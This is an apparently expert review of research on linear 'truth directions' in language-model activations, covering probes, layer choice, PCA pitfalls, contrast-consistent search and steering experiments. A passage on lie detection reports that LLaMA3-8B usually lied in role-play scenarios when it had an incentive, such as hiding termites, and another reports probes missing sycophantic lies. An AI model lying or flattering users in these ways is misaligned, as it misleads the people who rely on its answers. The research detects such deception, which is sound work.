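Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*) trained a separate linear probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the activations at each statement's final full stop. On simple city statements, the probes were almost perfect from layer 4. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers onwards also worked on negated statements.

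This matches the rotation in LLaMA-2-13B. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, and one that doesn't reverse explained about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in later layers the second explained more than the first. Someone who chose a layer only by its accuracy on affirmative statements would therefore pick one where the model has barely begun to represent truth independently of wording.

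Truth became separable much later when the model had to calculate. For sums like "37 + 15 = 52", the AUC was about 0.65 at layer 12, but true and false sums were clearly separate by layer 25. Expressions with two or three operations were still poorly separated at layer 25. Statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, also became separable late, with an AUC of 0.82 at layer 25. The same kind of statement with only two cities became separable as early as plain facts did. Poulis and colleagues think the model can check two cities directly, without counting.

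Harder statements in these tests are also longer, so length could explain part of the delay. The results still make it unlikely that a model computes whether statements are true at one fixed layer. A layer's activations can reflect whether a statement is true only if the model has computed this by that layer.

The truth direction also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put a question such as "Is the following correct?" before the city statements, the probe direction was almost orthogonal to the one for the bare statements in much of the network. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares truth directions with and without additional context in four models. The two directions were nearly orthogonal in early layers. They were closest around layer 15 in the LLaMA and Mistral models and at layers 20–25 in the smaller Qwen and SmolLM models. Near-orthogonality in the early layers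 is only weak evidence of two distinct kinds of truth, since random directions are nearly orthogonal too.

### Differences between paired statements

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) removes most of the unrelated variation before the decomposition instead of relying on uniform templates. It uses pairs of sentences that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Subtracting the false sentence's activation from the true one's cancels what they share, including the topic. The differences $d_1, \ldots, d_n$ form the rows of a matrix $D$, whose first singular direction serves as the truth direction.

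Unlike PCA, this method does not centre the rows. With $\bar d$ as the average difference,

$$D^{\top}D = n\,\bar d\,\bar d^{\top} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} (d_i - \bar d)(d_i - \bar d)^{\top} .$$

The first term contains the average shift from false to true. Centring would remove this term and leave only the variation between pairs. Swapping the two sentences in a pair turns $d_i$ into $-d_i$ but doesn't change $d_i d_i^{\top}$, so the method needs only one label, to decide which end of the direction means "true". Whoever writes the pairs still has to know the facts.

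The full stop at the end of each sentence was an essential control, because both sentences then end in the same token and any difference there must come from earlier positions. Without it, the last token is the answer word, so the measurement also includes the difference between "star" and "planet". The AUC at the embeddings, before the model has processed anything, then averaged 0.534 across six models instead of 0.5. The gap between the single direction and a full probe also shrank from 0.094 to 0.016, which would have made truth look more one-dimensional than it is.

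In Vicidomini's tests on 45 pairs of well-known facts, the truth direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B performed best at layer 16 of 28. This single direction reached an AUC of 0.938 on held-out pairs, and a full linear probe reached 0.989. On 250 pairs from CounterFact, a standard collection of factual statements that includes many obscure ones, the direction reached 0.792 and the probe 0.854.

Picking the best of 29 layers (28 plus the embeddings) inflates the score, because some layer will look good by chance. To measure this, Vicidomini randomly swapped the true and false labels within pairs and reran the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. The best AUC averaged 0.588 over 200 such runs, so that is the right baseline for a best-layer AUC in this experiment, rather than 0.5. In 95% of the runs, the best AUC stayed below about 0.664. None reached the observed 0.938, which gives a p-value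 of $1/201$, or about 0.005.

Vicidomini repeated the CounterFact test on 14 models from six families. AUC peaked between 36% of the depth in Llama-3.2-3B (layer 10 of 28) and 63% in the larger of two IBM Granite models (layer 20 of 32). Some peak locations are uncertain. In OLMo-2-1B, the peak AUC was only 0.616, with a sampling error of about 0.02, so neighbouring layers may be just as good. The paper also lists layer 11 as the peak of the smaller Granite model but uses block 19 as the peak in a later analysis.

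This is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and the models it tests have at most about 3 billion parameters. Its controls are better than those in much of the literature, but the results need replication by others and on larger models.

### Attention and feed-forward blocks

Vicidomini also fitted separate truth directions to the attention and feed-forward outputs at the peak layer. The table gives their AUC on CounterFact for seven of the 14 models.

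| Model | Residual stream | Attention output | Feed-forward output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.792 | 0.845 | 0.734 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.842 | 0.865 | 0.859 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.787 | 0.887 | 0.814 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.776 | 0.895 | 0.815 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.612 | 0.674 | 0.613 |
| Phi-2 | 0.691 | 0.822 | 0.716 |
| Granite-3B | 0.684 | 0.822 | 0.685 |

Attention came out ahead in all 14 models, but in four of them the lead was no larger than 0.03, the paper's threshold for a real difference. A lead for attention makes sense at the full stop, which contains no facts itself and can receive information about the rest of the sentence only through attention. The attention output even did better than the residual stream that includes it, probably because the stream also carries a lot of unrelated material from earlier layers.

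With a truth direction fitted just before the feed-forward block, the feed-forward output pointed towards "false" at the peak in all seven dense models with published figures. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the means for true and false statements differed by −0.41 standard deviations in the feed-forward output and by +1.31 in the attention output. The larger Granite model was an exception, with +0.47 for the feed-forward output. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small feed-forward networks, so the two sentences of a pair may go through different ones. In an earlier measurement, the feed-forward output seemed to support the truth direction at the peak and oppose it one layer later, but Vicidomini noticed that this direction came from the residual stream after the block and was therefore partly made of the output under test.

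Vicidomini got more direct evidence by setting the feed-forward outputs to zero in the three layers after the peak. The AUC at the end of those layers rose in all nine models tested, by 0.05 to 0.21. Setting the attention outputs to zero lowered the AUC in every model except the larger Granite, where it rose by 0.01.

Removing only the part of the feed-forward blocks' output that lies along the truth direction recovered just 0.014 of AUC on average. Most of the loss must therefore come from something other than erasing truth, such as adding unrelated material that makes the truth signal harder to read. In three models, removing the part orthogonal to the truth direction made truth less readable in later layers, so those layers seem to use some of that part.

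### Contradictions and paradoxes in Gemma 3

A contradiction such as "the object is entirely red and not red" differs from an ordinary false statement because no fact about the world could make it true. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, tested whether Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model from Google, separates such statements from coherent ones. The 85 prompts came from 17 families, each made up of a contradiction, paradox or philosophical puzzle, three rewordings of it, and a similar but coherent statement. Each prompt asked the model to classify the statement, and Lee read the activation at the prompt's last token.

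Linear probes performed at chance on the embeddings and peaked at layer 18, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) of 0.79. Each family of statements stayed entirely in either the training or the test data, so the probes couldn't succeed by recognising a reworded statement. Classifiers that used only the prompt's length or its words reached at most 0.54. Lee corrected for the choice of layer by multiplying the peak's p-value by the number of depths tested, which gave 0.0175.

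PCA on the same activations would have been misleading. At layer 12, PC1 held 92.2% of the variance and had a correlation of 0.99995 with the length of the activation vector. After Lee rescaled all vectors to the same length, PC1's share fell to 26.1%. PC1 can therefore reflect differences in length even when only one token per text is read. Without rescaling, a plot of the top two components at this layer mostly shows vector length, although a probe can already tell coherent statements from the others with a balanced accuracy of 0.69.

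The study is small, and Lee wrote every coherent statement as a control for a puzzling one, so the probes might detect some other difference between the two kinds. The model classified 58 of the 85 statements as paradoxes, including 8 of the 17 coherent ones, so the direction may reflect how odd a statement is in general. A false statement can also be coherent, so the layer 18 result is not direct evidence of where Gemma 3 represents truth.

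### How a truth direction can emerge in training

Language models learn to predict text without being told which statements are true. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that keeping track of truth helps models predict text because false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of annotated news articles, about 2.1% of event mentions were definitely false. Two mentions from the same article were both false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected if false mentions were spread at random.

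They tested the idea on artificial sequences with two subjects, each followed by an attribute. With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts but ignores whether the first attribute was correct can do no better than to give the correct second attribute a probability of about $\rho$. If there are many possible attributes, ignoring the first one costs, on average,

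$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits per prediction. That is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Even this small incentive was enough to produce a linear truth direction. With $\rho = 0.99$, a one-layer transformer memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches. At that stage it predicted the correct attribute with near certainty even in false sequences. The truth direction appeared abruptly at around 7,500 batches, and at about the same time the model became less confident after a false statement. Raising $\rho$ to 0.999 made the direction appear later, and it never appeared when all the training sequences were true.

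In this model, attention adds the attribute predicted from the subject to the negative of the attribute in the statement. If the two match, they cancel, so a true statement leaves a shorter vector than a false one. This difference in length becomes a linear direction only after normalisation divides each vector by its length.

For example, suppose every activation has a fixed component of length 1, and activations for false statements also have a mismatch component of length 2 at right angles to it. After normalisation, the fixed component is 1 for true statements and $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ for false ones, so a threshold on that component separates them. In the trained transformer, linear classifiers performed at chance before normalisation and succeeded after it, and the separation was visible in the first two principal components.

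Ravfogel and colleagues found the same order, memorisation first and truth later, in small transformers with two to nine layers trained on real sentences from CounterFact. They had grouped true sentences with true ones and false with false, so this doesn't show that ordinary text has the same effect. In the pretrained LLaMA3-8B, the correct answer to a statement was a fifth to a quarter as probable after false sentences as after true ones. This fits the hypothesis, but Ravfogel and colleagues regard their mechanism as one of several that could produce a truth direction.

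### Comparing layers across studies

The table gives each layer as a fraction of the model's depth. It includes layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, which Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) chose in *Truth is Universal* because the variance between true and false statements, relative to the variance within each group, was largest there.

| Study | Model | Layer | Depth | Token | How the layer was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
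| Marks and Tegmark | LLaMA-2-13B | 15 of 40 | 38% | Full stop | Last layer where patching near the full stop has a large effect |
| Bürger and colleagues | LLaMA3-8B | 12 of 32 | 38% | End of statement | Highest ratio of between-group to within-group variance |
| Poulis and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 32 | 13% | Full stop | First layer with a near-perfect probe on affirmative facts |
| Poulis and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | After 10 of 32 | Over 31% | Full stop | Same probe no longer reverses on negations |
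| Vicidomini | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16 of 28 | 57% | Full stop | Highest AUC of the SVD direction |
| Vicidomini | 14 small models | 8 to 20 | 36–63% | Full stop | Highest AUC of the SVD direction |
| Lee | Gemma 3 4B | 18 of 34 | 53% | End of prompt | Highest balanced accuracy for coherence |

The layers are not directly comparable because the methods measure different things. Patching shows where an activation still affects the answer, a variance ratio measures how much of the spread comes from truth, and a probe tests only whether the two groups are separable. Bürger and colleagues averaged their ratio over all 4,096 coordinates, so it can be low at a layer where one direction separates the groups perfectly. Poulis and colleagues found that this ratio peaks at different layers for different tasks. The identical 38% in the first two rows is therefore probably a coincidence. Studies also differ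 in whether they count layers from 0 or 1, which shifts the depth by about 3 percentage points.

Among versions of Llama 3 8B, which share one architecture, the layer where a truth direction appears varies widely with the criterion. A probe for simple facts works from layer 4. In preliminary tests by Ravfogel and colleagues, accuracy at classifying CounterFact statements peaked at layer 11 but stayed above 95% in all middle and late layers. The variance ratio peaks at layer 12, and single-step arithmetic becomes clearly separable only later. These differences span more of the network than those between the 14 models that Vicidomini tested with a single criterion.

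## Is truth one component or several?

A linear probe adds up an activation's coordinates with fixed weights, so it is a single direction. If a probe separates the true and false statements in one set, one direction is enough for that set. People who say truth has several dimensions mean that different sets of statements have different truth directions, so the number of dimensions they find depends on which sets they compare. Bürger and colleagues compared affirmative and negated statements and found two dimensions.

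### A general and a polarity-sensitive vector

They used six topics (cities, Spanish words, chemical symbols, animal classes, inventors' home countries and assorted scientific facts), each with an affirmative and a negated set. Their model approximates the activation at the end of statement $j$ in set $i$ as

$$\hat a_{ij} = \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\,t_G + \tau_{ij}\,p_i\,t_P .$$

The mean $\mu_i$ represents what the statements in a set share, such as topic and wording. The label $\tau_{ij}$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p_i$ is 1 for an affirmative set and −1 for a negated one. The general truth vector $t_G$ points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive vector $t_P$ does this only in affirmative sets. In negated sets it points the opposite way, from true to false. Bürger and colleagues found both vectors by least squares.

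In this model, going from false to true moves an affirmative statement by $2(t_G + t_P)$ and a negated one by $2(t_G - t_P)$. Someone who trains only on affirmative statements can't tell the two vectors apart and finds their sum, $t_A = t_G + t_P$. Along that direction, the gap between true and false negated statements is proportional to

$$(t_G - t_P)\cdot(t_G + t_P) = \|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2 .$$

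As with Marks and Tegmark's two features, the result depends on whether $t_G$ or $t_P$ is longer. For example, if they are orthogonal with lengths 3 and 4, true affirmative statements lie 10 units above false ones along $t_A$, while true negated statements lie 2.8 units below false negated ones.

Training on both affirmative and negated statements makes $t_P$ cancel out. In LLaMA3-8B, $t_G$ separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98 when affirmative and negated statements were pooled. The AUC of $t_P$ was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones, including on topics left out of the fit.

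$t_P$ tracks whether the city and the country belong together, which is the association feature that Marks and Tegmark proposed. Its coefficient $\tau p$ is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both statements with Italy instead. Despite the name "polarity-sensitive", $t_P$ therefore doesn't separate affirmative from negated statements. Polarity itself needs a third direction. As separate evidence that models represent polarity, *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) reports that copying a polarity representation between sentences about different events kept accuracy at 87.9–97.5% when the polarity was the same.

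Some statements don't involve $t_P$. Comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" separated along $t_G$ only.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that transfer from affirmative to negated statements depends more on the model than on the type of probe. This fits the formula, since the lengths of the two vectors can differ between models. But the paper's threshold for successful transfer is low, since any AUC above chance (0.5) counts.

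### PCA on averaged activations

To count the truth dimensions, Bürger and colleagues centered each set's activations, averaged them separately over its true and false statements, and ran PCA on the averages. For the six affirmative sets, PC1 explained about 60% of the variance and later components explained much less. When they added the negated sets, the first two components together explained over 60%. PC1 had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with $t_G$, and PC2 had one of 0.97 with $t_P$. No large third component appeared when they added German translations or statements joined by "and" or "or".

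The 60% is less impressive than it looks, because this procedure leaves few components to choose from. Half the statements in each set are true, and the centred activations sum to zero, so the average of the false statements is exactly the negative of the average of the true ones. If $v_i$ is the true average for set $i$, the covariance matrix is proportional to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{6} v_i v_i^{\top} .$$

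The twelve averages are six opposite pairs, so they span at most six dimensions. Even if the six topics had completely unrelated truth directions of equal length, PC1 would hold 17% of the variance.

PC1 could hold a sizable share of the variance by chance. Even with random labels, the averages would differ a little from zero, most of all in the smallest sets. The animal set has 164 statements and the city set 1,496. If Bürger and colleagues used every statement, and the sets have equal total variance in unrelated directions, PC1 would hold about 32% with random labels. Shared directions of variation would raise this figure. Shuffling the true and false labels within each set and repeating the PCA would give the right baseline. The observed 60% would probably exceed it, but by much less than a comparison with 4,096 dimensions suggests.

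A 60% share for PC1 requires only moderate similarity between the topics' truth directions. If all six $v_i$ have the same length and every pair has cosine $c$, PC1's share is $(1 + 5c)/6$, so 60% requires a cosine of 0.52, or an angle of about 59° between any two topics. If the model with $t_G$ and $t_P$ were exact, PC1's share would be 100% on the affirmative sets, and two components would together account for 100% once negations were included. The observed shares are lower, so a good part of the average difference between true and false lies outside the two vectors.

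The two components account for only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations, before centring by topic and averaging. Poulis and colleagues measured truth's share of the variance within single tasks, at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table compares the variance along each task's probe direction with the largest variance along any direction orthogonal to it.

| Statements | Truth direction | Largest orthogonal direction |
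|---|---|---|
| Cities | 17.0% | 29.3% |
| Negated cities | 13.6% | 8.5% |
| Two city statements joined by "and" | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| Counting among five cities | 1.1% | 42.6% |
| One-step arithmetic | 1.0% | 32.6% |
| Three-step arithmetic | 0.5% | 28.2% |

True and false one-step calculations are clearly separate at this layer, although the truth direction holds only 1% of the variance.

### What two directions leave out

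Bürger and colleagues also tested the two-dimensional account by removing $t_G$ and $t_P$ from the activations and training new truth directions on what remained. True and false city statements were still linearly separable. This makes sense if each topic has its own feature that correlates with truth, since $t_G$ and $t_P$ capture only what the topics have in common.

After the removal, a direction trained on affirmative and negated city statements no longer worked on other topics. But when Bürger and colleagues added statements joined by "and" to the training data, the new direction again worked on "and" and "or" statements about other topics. Topics therefore share some truth-related structure outside the two vectors, although PCA showed no large third component. Bürger and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis shows only that the truth subspace is "at least" two-dimensional, which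 is a safer conclusion than the paper's claim that the dimension "remains two" for more complex statements.

The two vectors do explain most of the transfer between simple statements. Without the removal, a direction trained on affirmative city statements worked on affirmative scientific facts but not on negated statements. Adding negated statements to the training data made the direction work on them too, and it also better separated true from false statements containing "and" or "or". Adding "and" and "or" statements to the training data helped only slightly more.

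Bürger and colleagues then built a lie detector that uses an activation's coordinates along $t_G$ and along a direction for polarity. On topics it had not trained on, its accuracy was 93.9%, compared with 94.6% for ordinary logistic regression. They also tested it on LLaMA3-8B's own replies in role-play scenarios, such as an estate agent with a reason to hide termites. On 49 clear lies and 55 clear truthful replies, its accuracy was 94%, compared with 79% for logistic regression. The model usually lied when it had an incentive to, so a detector could partly have picked up the incentive. Only six honest replies came from scenarios with an incentive. The detector classified 82% of these correctly on average over repeated training runs, but six replies are too few to show whether it relied on the incentive.

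The second dimension also depends on the layer. $t_P$ fades after layer 12 while $t_G$ grows, so Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-dimensional subspace is a transitional stage in the model's processing. Bürger and colleagues found similar subspaces in other models, but they chose the layers by the same variance ratio (layer 14 in LLaMA2-13B, 13 in Mistral-7B and 16 in Gemma-7B), so they may have found the same stage each time.

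### One axis against a full probe

Vicidomini compared a full linear probe with a single axis, the top singular direction of the differences between paired true and false sentences. The table gives the AUC of each in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Facts | Pairs | Single axis | Full probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 45 | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| CounterFact, many obscure | 250 | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
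| CounterFact mixed with TruthfulQA | 250 | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

Vicidomini concludes that truth is close to one-dimensional for facts a model knows, more spread out for facts it doesn't know, and different across categories of facts. The model completed only 64 of 200 CounterFact prompts correctly.

The evidence for an effect of knowledge is weak. With 45 pairs, the sampling error of an AUC of 0.938 is about 0.027, so the difference between gaps of 0.051 and 0.062 could easily be chance. Vicidomini also claims that the gap shrinks within each model family as knowledge increases, but the paper's figures for 14 models don't support this. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B scored slightly lower on knowledge than the base version (34% against 36% of prompts) and had a far smaller gap (0.007 against 0.098). The larger Granite model scored higher on knowledge than the smaller one and had a slightly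 larger gap. Across all 14 models, the correlation between knowledge and gap is about −0.08.

A bigger problem is that the gap doesn't measure the number of dimensions, because the full probe is also a single direction. Suppose truth shifts the first coordinate of an activation by 1 or −1, and the topic adds the same random amount, with a standard deviation of 2, to the first and second coordinates. The topic cancels within each pair, so the axis is the first coordinate. When we score individual statements, the topic no longer cancels, and the axis has an AUC of only 0.76. A probe that subtracts the second coordinate from the first separates the statements perfectly, so the gap is 0.24 even though truth moves the activations along only one direction.

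Adding the second singular direction to the classifier gives better evidence that more dimensions don't help. The AUC went from 0.938 to 0.931 on well-known facts and from 0.792 to 0.795 on CounterFact.

There is also better evidence that truth directions differ between categories. Vicidomini fitted a separate axis for each category of facts and compared how these axes are arranged in different models. The agreement was positive for all 91 pairs of models, with a mean of 0.798 after correcting for measurement noise. This agreement would not be expected if the differences between categories were only sampling errors.

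### What the top component of contrast pairs represents

The idea of finding truth in the differences between paired texts goes back to *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022). To extract a model's answers from its activations without labels, the paper turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two texts differ in their last word and in whether they are true. To remove the effect of the last word, Burns and colleagues subtracted the mean activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each one, and did the same for the "No" texts. One of their methods then runs PCA on the differences within pairs and uses the sign of each pair's PC1 score as the answer.

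This works only if the correct answer is the largest remaining source of variation. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) gave the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each pair. PC1 then separated the pairs by the added word, and its accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. In a more natural test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and PC1 tracked that opinion.

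Both texts in a pair end in the same added word, so a fixed "Banana" vector would cancel in the subtraction. The word must instead change how the activation responds to "positive" and "negative". After the means are gone, we can write the difference for pair $i$ as

$$d_i = y_i\,t + h_i\,u + e_i ,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 or −1 depending on the correct answer, $h_i$ is 1 or −1 depending on the added word, and $e_i$ is everything else. If the answer and the word are balanced and independent, they contribute variances of $\|t\|^2$ and $\|u\|^2$. With orthogonal vectors of lengths 2 and 3 and little other variation, PC1 is the word and PC2 is the answer.

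Burns and colleagues' main method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), tries to avoid this by using logic. It trains a probe to give the two texts of a pair, $x^+$ and $x^-$, probabilities that sum to 1 and are far from 0.5, by minimising

$$\big[p(x^+) + p(x^-) - 1\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2 .$$

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers. But Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS loss doesn't single out truth. Both terms of the loss are also zero for a probe that tracks any other yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether its text contains "Banana", if the probe sets $p(x^+)$ to 1 and $p(x^-)$ to 0 when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. In the Banana and Shed test, many of the CCS probes identified the added word with perfect accuracy.

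If a researcher knows or can find the distracting groups, a simple remedy is to normalise each group separately, which removes most of $h_i u$. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) does this after finding the groups by clustering the activations. In a similar test with added words, PC1 then separated the pairs by the correct answer again.

Vicidomini found that negation can play the same role as the added words. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, an axis derived from affirmative sentences had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones, while a general truth direction reached 0.954 on the negated ones. Vicidomini then mixed affirmative and negated pairs, without labeling which were negated, and took the top singular direction of their differences. That direction had a cosine of 0.959 with $t_P$ and 0.157 with $t_G$.

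The angle between the two truth directions explains why. The affirmative and negated directions had a cosine of −0.415. If the two shifts are equally long, the variances along $t_P$ and $t_G$ are in the ratio

$$\frac{\|t_P\|^2}{\|t_G\|^2} = \frac{1 + 0.415}{1 - 0.415} \approx 2.4 ,$$

so $t_P$ has to come first. Vicidomini describes this as recovering polarity without labels, though what the direction tracks is whether the subject and the predicate belong together. In LLaMA3-8B at layer 12, PC1 was $t_G$ instead. Someone who assumed that the top component is truth would have been right in one model and badly wrong in the other.

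### Truth directions across tasks

Truth directions can differ for reasons other than negation. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer to a question was correct. The correctness of a model's own answer differs from the truth of a statement someone else wrote, and it could partly reflect the model's confidence. They used seven question sets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and maths, mainly with Qwen 2.5 7B.

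Probes transferred well between similar collections of general-knowledge questions but usually poorly to other tasks. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, while the most similar pair was above 0.7. A probe trained on the six other collections did worse than one trained on the target task, as did the best weighted sum of the six other probes. A more complex nonlinear classifier did no better.

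The word "orthogonal" in the title is too strong for these cosines. Random directions in the model's 3,584 dimensions would have cosines near zero, so 0.5 would be a very strong alignment. A cosine of about 0.5 between topics would also produce the 60% that Bürger and colleagues report for PC1. One paper could therefore describe the same structure as a single dimension and another as nearly orthogonal directions. The failures to transfer are more convincing evidence than the cosines that truth has several components.

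*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compares correctness directions from school science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA in five models. The cosines between them were low. No pair had a cosine above 0.31, and in Llama-3.1-8B none exceeded 0.10 in absolute value.

Even a low cosine doesn't prove that two probes disagree, as Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, point out. Activations vary very little along most directions, and a probe's weights there hardly affect its scores. They therefore weight the cosine between probes $w_A$ and $w_B$ by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test data:

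$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}} .$$

Suppose the data have a variance of 1 along the first coordinate and 0.0001 along the second, with no correlation. The probes (1, 10) and (1, −10) have an ordinary cosine of −0.98, but a weighted cosine of 0.98.

In Llama-3.3-70B, the weighted cosine predicted how well a probe transferred with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. This is partly expected, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data, and one of those probes was trained on that kind of data and classifies it almost perfectly. Another probe with closely matching scores should also classify it well. The measure is still useful for showing that ordinary cosines can badly understate how much probes agree.

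Ying and colleagues found that probes transferred well between five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. But probes trained on these did little better than chance on sycophantic lies, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. The training that turns a base model into a chat model seems to cause part of this failure. Probes trained on the four kinds other than ethics had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

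A probe trained on all the data worked well on all of it, and Ying and colleagues conclude that both general and specific truth directions exist. They found five orthogonal general directions by repeatedly training a probe and removing its direction from the activations. After removing further general directions, they still found directions that worked for one kind of truth but were close to chance on the others.

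The number of directions found this way can exceed the number of dimensions that truth occupies. In the earlier example with two coordinates, truth affects only the first, but the best probe subtracts the second from the first. After we remove that probe's direction, the remaining direction still has an AUC of about 0.64, so the procedure finds a second truth direction. If we instead remove the first coordinate, along which the averages differ, the remaining coordinate doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones.

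The success of joint training doesn't show that the tasks share a feature either. If truth moves the first coordinate in one task and the second in another, the sum of the two coordinates can separate true from false in both. Azizian and colleagues similarly found that adding up their seven separate probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven tasks. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that general directions may be mixtures of specific ones. In Llama 8B, steering activations along most of the specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while steering along the general direction slightly reduced it.

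A stricter test for a shared truth feature is to train a probe on many tasks and try it on a new one. Azizian and colleagues' probes for whether an answer is correct mostly failed this test, while Bürger and colleagues' general truth direction passed it for simple statements on new topics.

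## Does the model rely most on its high-variance directions?

Removing high-variance directions usually harms a language model's predictions more than removing low-variance ones, but there are important exceptions. The evidence is easy to misread because it concerns three different properties of a direction:

- **Variance** is how widely the activations spread along the direction.
- **Readability** is whether a probe can predict a concept from the coordinate along it.
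- **Causal use** is whether changing the activations along it changes a given output.

### A direction with 1% of the variance

Suppose activations have two coordinates. The first is 10 for French text and −10 for English text. The second is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. If language and truth are balanced and independent, the variances are 100 and 1, so PC1 is the language coordinate and accounts for 99% of the variance. Suppose also that the model answers "true" whenever the second coordinate is positive. Setting the first coordinate to zero then removes 99% of the variance but changes none of the answers, because they depend only on the second coordinate.

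A probe can read the language perfectly from PC1, although the model's answer doesn't depend on PC1. A probe can also read truth from a coordinate that has no effect on the answer. If every French statement in the sample were true and every English one false, PC1 would separate true from false perfectly, but moving an activation along it still wouldn't change the answer.

The type of intervention matters too. Suppose an output depends linearly on the activation, and moving one unit along component $k$ changes it by $g_k$, the output's sensitivity to that component. Removing the component, by setting its coordinate to the mean, changes the output by an average squared amount of

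$$g_k^2\,\lambda_k ,$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the variance along the component. A component with variance 100 and sensitivity 0.5 scores 25, and so does one with variance 1 and sensitivity 5. Removing either does the same damage, but a step of length 1 along the second changes the output ten times as much. Removal tests therefore favour high-variance directions, while steps of a fixed length measure only sensitivity. Real models aren't linear, so this is only a rough guide for them.

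### Which truth directions change the answer

Marks and Tegmark compared how well truth directions can be read from activations with how much they affect the model's output. They gave LLaMA-2 two labelled statements about Spanish words and asked it to label a third. As the model processed the third statement, they added a truth direction to its activations or subtracted it. They did this at the statement's last word and full stop, in the layers that patching had identified. They scaled each direction so that adding it once would move the average false statement to the average true one, as measured by that direction's own probe.

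The outcome was the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". The score was the change in this difference divided by the normal gap between true and false statements. A score of 0 means no effect, and a score of 1 means that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse. For example, if the difference is normally 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones, raising it to 0.56 for false statements gives a score of $1.36/1.6 = 0.85$.

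| Probe's training statements | Method | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
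| Cities and negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| "Larger than" | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely or unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
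| Likely or unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13B model, the difference between the mean true and mean false activations had by far the largest effect on the model's answers. Logistic regression classified the Spanish statements about as accurately, but its directions changed the answers much less. In the 70B model, the methods had more similar effects, and none was consistently best at turning true into false.

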